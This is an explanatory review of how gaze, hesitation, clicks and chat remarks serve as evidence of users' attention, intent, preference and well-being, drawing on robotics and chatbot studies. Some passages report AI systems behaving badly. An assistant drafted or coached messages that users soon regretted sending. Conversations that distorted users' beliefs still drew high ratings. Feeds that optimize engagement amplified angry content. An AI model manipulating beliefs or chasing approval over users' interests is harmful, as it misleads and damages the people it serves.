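# Gaze, hesitation and other implicit behavioral signals as evidence of user intent

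## Deciding what a signal is supposed to show

Implicit behavioral signals are things people do while using a computer, robot or chatbot that carry some information about what they want. For example, someone looks at one object longer than another, hesitates before answering, corrects what a machine did, or gives up and leaves. A system records this behavior during ordinary use, and the person doesn't give it as a rating or instruction. Explicit feedback is a rating, choice or statement that a person gives to express an opinion. Engineers use implicit signals to guess a person's next action, to rank search results and social media posts, and, more recently, to train language models.

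A woman sits at a kitchen table next to a robot arm that can pass her things. She glances at a mug, pauses, reaches towards it and then stops. From a camera recording, software could conclude that she noticed the mug, that she wants it now, that she likes it better than the glass beside it, or that a hot drink would do her good. The glance supports the first conclusion far better than the last. The stop makes the recording harder to interpret, since she may have changed her mind, remembered that the coffee is scalding, or seen the arm move.

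### Four targets

Those conclusions concern four different things. Her attention is on what she is looking at and thinking about. Her present intent is what she is trying to do now. Her preference is which outcome she would rather have, and by how much. The fourth is what is good for her, which can differ from her preference because people sometimes want things that harm them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that writers on AI often conflate these. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical paper on what AI systems should be aligned with, makes the clearest attempt to separate them. Its candidates include a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behavior reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, and her well-being. The list reasonably omits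 attention, which would be an odd thing for an AI system to serve. But attention is what an eye tracker comes closest to measuring, so anyone who works with gaze has to start there.

A person's attention can shift without any change in intent, as when something catches the eye. In *Gaze-Based Intention Recognition for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Belcamino, Carfi and colleagues (2024) built a robot that fetched parts while a person assembled a stool. Their software treated a look at the worktable as a sign that the person was busy, and a look towards the robot's area as a sign that she was idle and ready for the next part. The rule is sensible for this task, because people need to watch what their hands are doing during assembly, and ten participants liked the system about as well as one that used motion sensors on their hands and wrists. But a person who looks up because the robot's arm jerked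 still intends to finish the screw, and the researchers call the rule a simplification. Assembly took 806 seconds on average with gaze and 618 with the motion sensors, but that gap is weak evidence because there were only ten participants and their times varied widely. The researchers did not report how often the software misclassified a glance.

The best evidence on how attention relates to preference comes from social media. In early 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for two minutes or more. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the top ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts those users followed. They then asked users whether they wanted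 to see more tweets like each one. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. The ranking also depends on replies and retweets, so the study does not isolate attention. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, also found a gap between engagement and preference. Feeds built on what participants said they wanted differed from the engagement-maximizing feed even more than a random feed did.

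A person's behavior can make her intent clear without showing what she prefers. The woman at the table may reach for the mug because the glass she likes better is in the dishwasher. Gabriel observes that behavior gives reliable information only about choices people actually face, and she could not choose the glass. The same problem arises in conversation. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and says only later that it should be vegan. The user's first message stated her intent accurately, but the system could not learn that preference from it.

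None of the first three settles what is good for a person either. Attention is a poor guide because, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes, someone may click on a link without benefiting from it. Intent is little better. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with the AI assistant Claude and found a group of about 50 cases in which users sent messages, often to partners and relatives, that the assistant had drafted or coached. These users did what they had set out to do, but many regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

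The same researchers also have evidence on preference, from a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions drew a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings stayed above average even where users had visibly taken up false beliefs, but fell well below average where users had acted on the assistant's words in ways they often came to regret. People apparently mark an answer down once they notice the harm. The size of the effect is uncertain because users chose whether to rate, and no one knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, explicit ratings miss the fourth target, as implicit signals do.

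*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences are informative about a person's values and can stand in for them, but should not be the target themselves. Every signal discussed here is likewise a proxy, a measure that stands in for what developers care about, and they cannot check it without first saying what that is. They can compare a guess about a user's intent with what she does next, but may need weeks of follow-up to check a claim about what is good for her.

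### Signals people send and signals that escape them

People working side by side rely on speech and gesture, and also on noticing when a colleague is busy. A colleague who speaks means to be understood, but a busy colleague's behavior shows that she is busy even though she isn't trying to communicate it.

This difference does not exactly match the one between explicit and implicit signals. Suppose a user realizes that a video feed tracks viewing time, so she flicks quickly past a clip to see fewer like it. The system records this as ordinary behavior, but she means it as a message. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), a paper on predicting human decisions in robotics, stresses that people adapt in this way to their best guess about how a system works. Once they do, a quick flick no longer indicates what it did when they weren't thinking about how the system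 would use it. A pause before an answer is harder to control, and most people do not know they made one.

Written language is hard to classify because the same message can be both explicit and implicit. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a user who follows up with "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The message is an explicit instruction about the plot, but it is only implicit evidence that the first plot fell short, because the user was not passing a verdict on it. Researchers also use the term "implicit" loosely. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which Meta researchers trained a model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions in the company's chatbot, calls those reactions implicit signals. But a user who long-presses an answer to attach a heart is rating it, so the heart is explicit feedback.

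### Why developers want signals that nobody gave

The usual reason for relying on implicit signals is that few users give explicit ratings. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of users who give feedback such as a thumbs-up at 1 to 3%. The figure comes from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training language models with users' complaints. The sentence in *DRIFT* that gives the figure cites only a May 2024 blog post by Tuomas Lounamaa on the website of Nebuly, a vendor, and cites it for the remark that most users are passive consumers. The figure therefore has no traceable measurement behind it.

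There is good evidence that few answers get a rating, but it is much less clear how many people never rate. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers using a coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and left a rating in about 2% of conversations. At Meta, Han and colleagues report, roughly 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. These figures don't measure the share of users who rate, which could be high even if each person rated only one answer in a hundred. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports that among ChatGPT users who explained in a survey why they had not rated answers, 35% did not know about the option and 27% lacked the time or interest.

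Explicit ratings are scarce, and Wang and colleagues note that the people who give them often hold extreme opinions. Implicit signals are available for more interactions. Nam and colleagues ran automatic sentiment analysis on developers' prompts and found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, more than thirteen times the rate of explicit ratings. In a sample that two of the researchers labeled by hand, the software agreed with the human label 75% of the time. Tone reflects the developer's opinion of an answer, and a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer that she does not understand.

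Using people's behavior as evidence of what they want is a much older idea than chatbots. In the 1990s researchers in human-computer interaction built interfaces that let people select things on a screen by looking at them. Oard and Kim wrote about implicit feedback for recommender systems in 1998, and in 2002 Thorsten Joachims used clicks to improve search engines. In 2019 Braden Hancock and colleagues described a chatbot that estimated how satisfied its users were, kept the turns that went well as training data and asked for feedback when they went badly. People seldom click on anything when they chat with a language model, so researchers turned to what users type. *WildFeedback* (2024), which built a dataset from real conversations with ChatGPT, found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations, with dissatisfaction far more common.

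Researchers disagree about whether such remarks are useful for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi judged them a noisy learning signal, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that they help. They planted errors in good answers and had models revise the answers with and without simulated user feedback. A small model repaired 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it, and a larger model repaired 95.6% and 86.3%. The gains were similar with remarks from real users, but in that test the automatic check for whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators, so the planted errors are stronger evidence. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that AI judges often chose the revision that still contained the error, which may explain why earlier work saw little benefit.

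### From a glance to a probability

A signal rarely proves anything. It shifts the odds, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Suppose that, before the woman looks anywhere, the chance that she wants the mug is 0.20. This is the prior. Suppose also that she would give the mug a long look with probability 0.7 if she wanted it and 0.2 if she did not. Then she looks. The updated probability, or posterior, is the share of all long looks that come from wanting the mug:

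P(wants mug | long look) = (0.20 × 0.7) / (0.20 × 0.7 + 0.80 × 0.2) = 0.14 / 0.30 ≈ 0.47

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds are 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the look is if she wants the mug than if she does not, is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.875, which is again a probability of 0.47. A fairly strong cue has more than doubled the estimate, but she is still slightly more likely not to want the mug than to want it. Whether the arm should move at 0.47 depends on how bad a wrong guess would be.

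The arithmetic is trivial, but finding the 0.7 and the 0.2 is hard. One approach, Bayesian inverse planning, starts from a model of how a person with a given goal and given beliefs would act, and calculates how probable the observed actions are under each possible goal. Bayes' rule then uses these probabilities to infer the goal from the actions, as *AutoToM* (2025) explains. *MindZero* (2026), which applies the method to assistants that offer help unasked, notes that it is demanding because the possible goals and beliefs are endless and each one requires planning ahead on the person's behalf.

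A common mistake is to count one piece of evidence twice. Suppose the camera also detects a pause, which has the same probabilities as the look, 0.7 and 0.2. Multiplying by 3.5 again gives odds of about 3.06 and a probability of 0.75. This is correct only if the look and the pause are independent once we know whether she wants the mug. Now suppose someone had just set the mug down with a bang, and the noise made her both look and pause, so that the two always occurred together. The second factor should be the likelihood ratio of the pause given that she looked. Here that ratio is 1, so the pause adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.47.

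Chang and colleagues recorded people's gaze and mouse movements as they compared two chatbot answers side by side, then tried to predict which answer each person would prefer. On long answers, mouse and gaze moved together because people had to put the pointer in the text box to scroll. Models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time. Accuracy rose to 62.7% with mouse features added, 60.9% with gaze features added, and 64.2% with both. Adding gaze to a model that already used mouse features therefore raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, with standard errors of about one point. Overlap between the cues is a likely reason the gain was small, though noisy webcam tracking could be another.

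### From choices to reward models

Choices are noisy too. People tend to pick the option they like better, and pick it more reliably the bigger the difference, but they do not pick it every time. The logistic choice rule, known for pairs of options as the Bradley-Terry model, puts this in a formula. If u(A) and u(B) are the values a person places on two options, then

P(chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

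The probability that she chooses A is 0.5 if the options have equal value, 0.73 if A is better by one unit, and 0.95 if A is better by three. A single choice is therefore another piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio. She is about 2.7 times as likely to choose A if it is better by one unit than if it is worse by one unit. Even with this rule, however, many different sets of values can fit the same behavior.

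A reward model is trained to predict how much people will like an output. Usually, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model scores each answer, the logistic function turns the difference between the scores into the probability that an annotator would pick one over the other, and training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices more probable. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score well, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A later method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

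This procedure does not require the data to be about preference. Han and colleagues trained one reward model on pairs that expert annotators had judged for helpfulness, and another to predict whether a message would receive a heart. Users tended to leave hearts in chats about personal bonding or to end a conversation warmly. They seldom left one on a refusal, even when refusing was right, so the second model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals.

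## Finding the object a person means from where they look

Before software can treat a person's glance as evidence that they want a mug, it has to determine that they were looking at the mug and not at the glass beside it. Robotics researchers usually track gaze with glasses that carry small cameras. In *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, Aronson, Santini and colleagues (2018) used a pair with an infrared camera pointed at one eye and a second camera pointed at the scene. To calibrate the glasses, the wearer looks at several known points while the software records where the pupil appears in the eye camera's image. The software then fits a quadratic equation that converts any pupil position into a spot in the scene camera's image. Accuracy falls if the glasses slip after calibration.

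Researchers report an eye tracker's error as an angle. The resulting offset on an object is roughly the distance to the object times the tangent of that angle. In *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration*, Huang, Andrist and colleagues (2015) used glasses accurate to 0.5°, an offset of about half a centimeter at an arm's length of 60 cm. An error of 1° gives an offset of about 1 cm at that distance and 5 cm at 3 m. An offset of 1 cm hardly matters if the object is a mug, but it could if the object is one of two pills lying side by side.

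Errors in real use are often larger. In *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Huang and Mutlu (2016) asked people wearing eye-tracking glasses from the same maker to look at four items on a menu, one at a time, and name each. The software identified the right item 81% of the time, and when it was wrong, it usually chose an adjacent item. Aronson and colleagues discarded almost two thirds of their trials because the gaze data failed their quality checks.

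In these studies, an eye tracker records about thirty gaze points per second. The eyes alternate between fixations, which typically last 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, and fast jumps called saccades. To find the fixations, software groups consecutive points that stay within a small area for a minimum time. Aronson and colleagues set these limits at 25 pixels and 0.08 seconds. When the eyes follow a moving robot arm, the gaze point drifts steadily, and the software splits one smooth movement into several false fixations. The researchers therefore merged neighboring groups and relabeled a merged group as tracking if its two ends were far apart.

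The last step is to match each fixation to an object. If the software knows where everything is, it can extend a line from the eye and choose the object that the line hits or passes closest to. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a margin of 1° around each object to allow for tracking error. When a gaze point fell within the margins of two objects, its system selected neither. Other designs don't need to locate the user's head. In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven, 2026), the user looks at a pictogram stuck to an object, such as a "Drink" sign on a cup, and software finds the same object in the robot's camera image. The system identified the user's selection correctly in up to 97.9% of measurements.

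### Why the eyes arrive first

People use vision to plan a reach, so their eyes usually land on an object before the hand starts to move. Their eyes often move to the next object before the hand arrives. *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (Aronson and Admoni, 2022) cites Hayhoe's finding that people making sandwiches looked at the target in 87% of their reaches.

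For *MoGaze*, a dataset of human movement, Kratzer, Bihlmaier and colleagues (2020) recorded seven people setting and clearing a table. The recordings total three hours and 1,627 pick-and-place actions, with gaze data for six of the seven people. Using the three seconds around each pick, the researchers tried to predict which object a person was about to pick up. The simplest method, choosing the object nearest the line of gaze, did better than a neural network that used both gaze and body posture, though a network trained on so few people may have had too little data. The simple method was most accurate only about half a second before the pick, and then got worse because people who have planned a grasp start looking at other things.

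People also often look at an object before they ask for it. Huang and colleagues recorded 13 pairs of people in which a "customer" asked a "worker" for sandwich ingredients, one at a time, from a table of 23. In 65% of 276 requests, customers asked for the ingredient they had looked at last. The researchers then trained a classifier on four measures: how often the customer glanced at an ingredient, how long the first glance lasted, how long all the glances lasted together, and whether the customer looked at it last. The classifier predicted the requested ingredient 76% of the time, compared with 4 to 11% for a random guess. Total looking time was the most useful measure.

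Huang and colleagues report that correct predictions came an average of 1.8 seconds before the spoken request, but a robot would get less warning than that. They counted from the last time the prediction changed, and software running live can't determine whether a prediction will change again. At that last change, the classifier gave the right ingredient an average probability of only 0.36, which rose to 0.75 by the time the customer spoke.

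Huang and Mutlu used this classifier to control a robot arm that served fruit. Twenty-four people ordered from a menu of 12 fruits, and the arm began moving towards the predicted fruit before they spoke. On average, it grasped the fruit 6.3 seconds after the request, 2.5 seconds sooner than a version that waited for the spoken request. But only 56% of its 120 predictions were right. In 26 of the 53 failures, the tracker recorded no look at the fruit the person then asked for, perhaps because some people had already chosen it during the previous order. When the tracker did record such a look, accuracy was 77.5%. The earlier test was also easier because the researchers left out 58 requests with too much missing gaze data.

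The arm saved time even when it guessed wrong, because many wrong guesses were next to the right fruit and it did not close its gripper until the person spoke. Only two participants said they preferred the version that waited, and one of them found the moving arm "freaky". Another participant noticed that the arm moved toward whatever they were looking at "before I even made a decision".

### The Midas touch

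Robert Jacob, a researcher in human-computer interaction, called this problem the Midas touch, because a gaze-controlled machine may treat everything a person looks at as a command, much as King Midas turned everything he touched to gold. People also look at things to inspect them, to compare them or because something moved. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt et al., 2026) lists stress, overlapping objects and tracking error as further causes of accidental selection. It also quotes a participant in an earlier interview study who was looking at the interviewer while focusing on a bottle behind him.

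The usual remedy is a dwell threshold, the shortest unbroken look that counts as a selection. Chan, Crouch and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework using Augmented Reality*, chose 0.8 seconds by trial and error. Most fixations are shorter than that, so a person can scan a table without selecting anything. A higher threshold filters out more accidental looks but slows every selection and misses more of the looks that reflect intent. The invented figures below show this trade-off for the woman and the mug, starting from a 0.20 chance that she wants it.

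| Threshold | Chance of a look this long if she wants the mug | Chance if she does not | Likelihood ratio | Chance she wants it, given the look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 s | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.64 |
| 2 s | 0.15 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.79 |

A two-second look is strong evidence that she wants the mug, but a system with that threshold would miss 85% of the times she wanted it. Real users compensate by learning to stare. Gaze then becomes an explicit instruction rather than an implicit signal, and the user has to spend two seconds on each object.

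Even if a robot waits for only a moderately long look before inferring which object a person wants, it may save little time, because the person may already be reaching for the object. In Chan and colleagues' study, 37 people each worked with a robot arm to move 15 blocks across a table, and the robot chose a different block if the person had looked at its first choice for 0.8 seconds. The task took 181 seconds with this feature and 179 without it. Conflicts in which a participant grabbed a block the robot had already committed to occurred 0.38 times per trial with the feature and 0.49 times without it, a small difference given how much trials varied.

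In some designs, the robot uses the person's gaze to pick out a candidate object, then waits for a button press or a spoken word before acting. This prevents most accidental commands, but the user still has to give an explicit signal.

### Gaze alongside a joystick

People who control a robot arm with a joystick look around differently from people who use their own hands, because they have to watch the arm too. In a 2018 study, Aronson and colleagues asked participants to steer a robot's fork over one of three pieces of food. They called a look at the food a planning glance if the joystick was idle and a monitoring glance if the person was moving the arm. Participants made a planning glance before their first movement in 76% of trials, but only about 14% of all joystick movements had a planning glance in the second before they began. Monitoring glances were more common when people slid the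 arm forwards or sideways than when they rotated it, presumably because they were judging the distance to the food.

Both kinds of glance show which piece of food the person wants. The planning glance is more valuable because it can come before the joystick's movement indicates the target. In *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, Aronson, AlMutlak and Admoni (2021) found that predictions based on gaze were more accurate than those based on the joystick, and that using the order of the glances improved them further. But more accurate predictions don't always make the robot more helpful, and Aronson and Admoni worked out when they do.

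They start from a common model of how people use a joystick. The better an input serves the user's goal, the more likely she is to make it:

P(input | goal) = e^Q(input, goal) / sum of e^Q over all possible inputs

Here Q measures how good an input is for reaching that goal. With two possible inputs, this is the logistic choice rule from the previous section. The robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal after each input, then adds the movement with the highest average value across the goals, weighted by those probabilities.

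Suppose two cups stand to the right of the robot's hand, one higher than the other, and each is equally likely to be the goal. Once the hand is close, pushing up is three units better than pushing down if the user wants the upper cup, and three units worse if she wants the lower one. She pushes up. That input has a probability of 0.95 if she wants the upper cup and 0.05 if she wants the lower one, so the likelihood ratio is about 20 and the robot can help with confidence. Gaze would add almost nothing here. It would also add nothing at the start, when the hand is far away, because the best movement is then to the right whichever cup she wants.

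Gaze improves the robot's help only between those two points, where the best movement is diagonal but the user may still be pushing right. Many robot arms move in six ways while the joystick controls only two at a time, so she often can't make the ideal movement. Pushing right is then equally probable whichever cup she wants (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the chance that she wants the upper cup stays at 0.5. If she has looked at the upper cup, and she is four times as likely to do so when she wants it, the chance rises to 0.8 and the arm can start moving up.

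Aronson and Admoni tested the idea with people who used a joystick to pick up one of two cups. The robot based its help on the joystick, gaze or both. The combined version treated the two signals as independent once the goal is known. Adding gaze to the joystick shortened trials and reduced steering, but only when the gaze prediction came early enough. Gaze alone performed poorly. Many trials never produced a clear prediction, partly because people look at the robot so much and can finish a task without looking at their goal. Aronson and Admoni also cite a study by Razin and Feigh in which adding gaze to data on the robot's motion did not improve predictions. Gaze therefore helps in this setting mainly when it comes early and the joystick is uninformative.

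### From an object to a task

A robot that detects someone looking at a coffee pod still has to work out what to do with it. Until recently, researchers had to write rules or collect training data for each task. *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMMA, a system that instead uses a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes both images and text, to decide what to do. GAMMA works in five steps.

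1. The user puts on eye-tracking glasses and looks at the relevant objects in turn, for example a coffee pod and then a coffee machine. The software registers a fixation when her gaze stays within 15 pixels for at least two seconds.
2. Printed markers in the workspace show where the glasses are relative to the robot's camera. The software projects the 3D points recorded by the robot's camera into the glasses' image, and picks the point closest to her gaze. She has to stay near the robot's camera to keep the error down.
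3. The software draws numbered dots on the robot's image to mark the fixations. The vision-language model first lists the objects near the dots and then names the task the user most likely has in mind.
4. GAMMA converts the task into a series of robot skills. Their order can differ from the order of the looks. A user may look at a glass of milk and then a microwave, but the robot has to open the microwave before it picks up the glass.
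5. Other models outline the object and propose nine ways to grip it. The vision-language model chooses one, and the arm moves.

Tay and colleagues compared five models on the third step. The best, Gemini Pro, was right in 94% of 30 tabletop scenes built in the lab. On 45 scenes from DROID, a collection of robot recordings from less controlled settings, it was right 73% of the time. GPT-4o also scored 73% on these scenes, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 37%. Each model had to choose among ten instructions, so guessing would have scored 10%. The researchers annotated the DROID scenes themselves, so the 73% measures how well the model interprets marked points and doesn't include the errors of a real tracker. Gemini Pro did worse at choosing a grip, picking a suitable one from still images 60% of the time and taking about 25 seconds to do it.

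Six students then tried GAMMA and a simpler system on four tasks. In the simpler system, each virtual button on a screen moved the arm in one direction for as long as the user looked at it. GAMMA took less than half as much of the user's time, and users found it less demanding. Four of the six still preferred the buttons, and one reason they gave was "having more direct control". It's hard to separate a wish for control from annoyance at failed grips, because a GAMMA user who saw the arm going wrong could not correct it and had to try again. None of the participants had a motor disability, although such systems are mainly for people with one.

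Tay and colleagues also recorded how the students looked at objects before they were taught how either system worked. The two-second rule could interpret the gaze of five of the six students. The sixth also kept looking at the robot, much as joystick users do to monitor it.

*Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses gaze to identify objects that are hard to specify in words. A person can ask for bread, but if there are several identical loaves, it is easier to look at the right one. The system uses a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. When the user speaks a trigger, software compares visual features to find the object she is looking at in the robot's image, without printed markers, and outlines it. For tasks where a particular part matters, such as a handle, it adds a bright spot there. The model also receives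 the location as a separate input when it generates movements. The robot then tracks the chosen object until the next trigger, so the user can look elsewhere.

The researchers tested Gaze2Act on a humanoid robot, with 50 trials per task. In the bread task, the robot went for the intended object 98% of the time, against 28 to 40% for three systems that relied on language, even though those systems received the clearest instruction available. Language was enough in some cases, such as when the objects were cups, where the best language-based system was right 96% of the time and Gaze2Act 92%. Zuo and colleagues also describe GazeVLA, another 2026 system, in which gaze data helps train a model to learn what people intend when they handle objects.

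### Coarse and precise work

The more a robot does by itself after a glance, the more an error in that glance matters. In a study by He and colleagues, 16 people collected rocks with a simulated lunar robot arm in virtual reality. They either moved the arm with a joystick throughout, or looked at a rock and pressed a button to confirm it, and the robot picked it up. In the gaze version, they chose where to put the rock the same way. Each rock took 47.7 seconds with the joystick and 18.4 with gaze. Most of the time saved was in picking up the rock, and participants rated the gaze version as less demanding.

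Gaze alone doesn't explain the time saved, because the robot also did the moving. A user who chose rocks with a mouse might have saved as much. The simulator also supplied the exact position of every rock, which a robot on the Moon would have to estimate.

When participants could put a rock anywhere on a platform 30 cm wide, every placement succeeded with both gaze and joystick, and rocks landed slightly closer to the center with gaze. When the target was a 10 cm square, the joystick did better, with an average error of 2.4 cm compared with 4.1 cm for gaze, and a success rate of 93.8% compared with 87.5%. The robot used the point where the line of gaze met the platform as its placement point, so tracking errors became placement errors, while joystick users could keep adjusting until they let go of the rock. He et al. recommend using gaze to choose the target and giving the operator manual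 control for the stages that need precision.

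## Judging which option a person prefers from where they look

A person choosing between two cups usually looks at both, so a single look shows only that she is considering one of them, though the overall pattern of her looks may show more. In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. People looked at both faces about equally until roughly the last second before they pressed a key, when their gaze shifted towards the face they were about to choose. In difficult choices, it ended up there as much as 83% of the time. The researchers called this shift the gaze cascade. Each version of the task had only five participants, but others have since found the same pattern with snacks, gambles and images.

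There are three ways to explain why people look more at the option they choose, and anyone using gaze as evidence needs to know which is right. Looking at something could make people like it more, in which case a flashing border around one option can change the preference that a system is trying to measure. People could look longer at what they already like, in which case gaze could reveal a preference before the person acts on it. Or they could have already decided and be looking at their choice while their hand moves to it, in which case gaze mostly predicts a click that is about to happen. Shimojo and colleagues thought the first two form a loop, in which looking increases liking and liking leads to more looking.

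There is good evidence that an option's value can draw a person's gaze. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp, 2018) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 23 people had under two seconds to choose between two colored rectangles that stood for gambles. A third rectangle appeared with them, but the screen marked it as unavailable after a tenth of a second. The more a rectangle was worth, the longer people looked at it, even if it was the unavailable one.

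Novelty can also draw the eyes. Cavanagh, Malalasekera and colleagues (2019), in *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes*, trained two macaques to choose between pictures that predicted different amounts or chances of reward. The monkeys tended to look first at the more valuable picture, about 150 milliseconds after the pictures appeared. When one picture was new and the other familiar, they tended to look first at the new one but did not choose it more often. Software that treated their first look as a preference would have overestimated how much they liked novelty.

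### A model in which looking changes the choice

The best-known mathematical account of gaze and choice is the attentional drift-diffusion model, from Krajbich, Armel and Rangel's *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (2010). In their study, 39 students rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices between pairs of them while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In the ordinary drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence adds up until it reaches the threshold for one option. The attentional version also assumes that a person gives less weight to the option she is not looking at.

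Let x be the balance of evidence, which starts at 0. While she looks at the left option, x changes every millisecond according to

x(t) = x(t−1) + d(r_left − θ·r_right) + noise

and while she looks at the right option, according to

x(t) = x(t−1) + d(θ·r_left − r_right) + noise

Here r_left and r_right are her ratings of the two options, and d sets how fast evidence builds up. She chooses left if x reaches +1 and right if it reaches −1. θ (theta), between 0 and 1, is the share of the unattended option's value that still counts. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference. The best fit for the whole group was 0.3, which means an option lost 70% of its value while the student was looking at the other. When the researchers fitted the model to each student separately, θ averaged 0.52 and varied a lot, so a system that used 0.3 for everyone would misjudge many people.

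Suppose a person rates the left snack 5 and the right snack 4, and θ is 0.3. While she looks left, the drift is 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8, which favors the left snack. While she looks right, it is 0.3 × 5 − 4 = −2.5, which favors the right one. If she divides her time equally, the average drift is 0.65, so she leans towards the snack she rated higher. If she spends 60% of the time looking right, the average is 0.4 × 3.8 − 0.6 × 2.5 = 0.02, so she barely leans towards the left snack.

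| Share of looking at the right snack | Average drift towards the left snack | Approximate chance she chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 66% |
| 60% | 0.02 | 50% |
| 65% | −0.30 | 43% |

The last column uses the speed and noise that Krajbich and colleagues fitted. It treats the drift as constant for simplicity, although the drift changes every time her eyes move. With θ at 1, the chance would be 73%, the same as under the logistic choice rule for a difference of one unit. Her ratings are the same in all three rows, so if the model is correct, an observer who sees her look mostly at the snack on the right and then choose it learns little about which snack she likes better.

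Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to half of the choices, and it predicted the other half well. Students tended to choose the snack they had looked at last, and the one they had looked at longer, even after the researchers allowed for the ratings. Students were no more likely to look first at the better snack than at the worse one. They looked left first 74% of the time, and those who did so more often also tended to choose the left snack more often. A developer who inferred snack preferences from their gaze would therefore be partly measuring the effect of screen position.

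The good fit does not show why looking and choosing go together, and Krajbich and colleagues say that their data alone cannot establish that looking affects choice. Li and Ma (2021), in *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice*, explained the same data differently. In their model, looking at a snack makes a person more certain of how much she would enjoy it, and people dislike uncertainty:

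utility = expected value − A × uncertainty

where A measures how much she dislikes being unsure. A longer look can raise or lower the expected value, but it always reduces the uncertainty. This model fitted the snack data better than the original attentional model, and worse than a version of the original whose thresholds fall as time passes.

### Experiments that control where people look

Changing where people look tests more directly whether looking affects choice. Shimojo and colleagues showed two similarly attractive faces alternately on the left and right of a screen, one for 0.9 seconds at a time and the other for 0.3. After six rounds, people chose the face they had seen for longer 59% of the time. After two rounds, there was no clear effect. There was also no clear effect when both faces appeared in the center of the screen or when people kept their eyes still, so the researchers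 concluded that moving the eyes mattered as well as seeing the face. These control groups had only ten people each, so they could have missed a small effect.

In *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked 61 participants to choose between two clouds of flickering dots. Just before each choice, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds, often beside one of the clouds. It drew participants' eyes even though they had been told to ignore it. About half the participants chose which cloud to gamble on, with more dots paying more, and the others judged which cloud had more dots on average. Moving the flash from one side to the other shifted choices as much as a difference of 11 dots between the clouds would in the gambling group, and 8 dots in the judging group. The clouds averaged 110 to 150 dots.

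Pleskac and colleagues attribute the extra three dots to an effect of attention on value, and the gap remained when they compared people who were equally good at telling the clouds apart. But most of the shift also occurred in people who were only counting, so that part doesn't need to be explained by liking. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, a brain-imaging study, gives some separate support for an effect during the decision, since it found that gaze strengthened the signals of accumulating value in one frontal area.

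Shifting where people look usually has only a small effect on what they choose. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which such manipulations typically moved choices by about 2 to 4 percentage points from an even split. The attentional model suggests a much larger effect. If two snacks are both rated 5 and a person spends 60% of her looking time on one of them, the rough calculation used in the table gives a 67% chance that she chooses it. The comparison is loose because experiments differ in how strongly they shift gaze, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the link between gaze and choice comes from something other than gaze influencing choice.

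### When the eyes follow a silent decision

Zylberberg and colleagues, including a creator of the attentional model, looked for that source in existing data from six food-choice studies. They derived two predictions from the idea that looking at an option multiplies its value during a decision.

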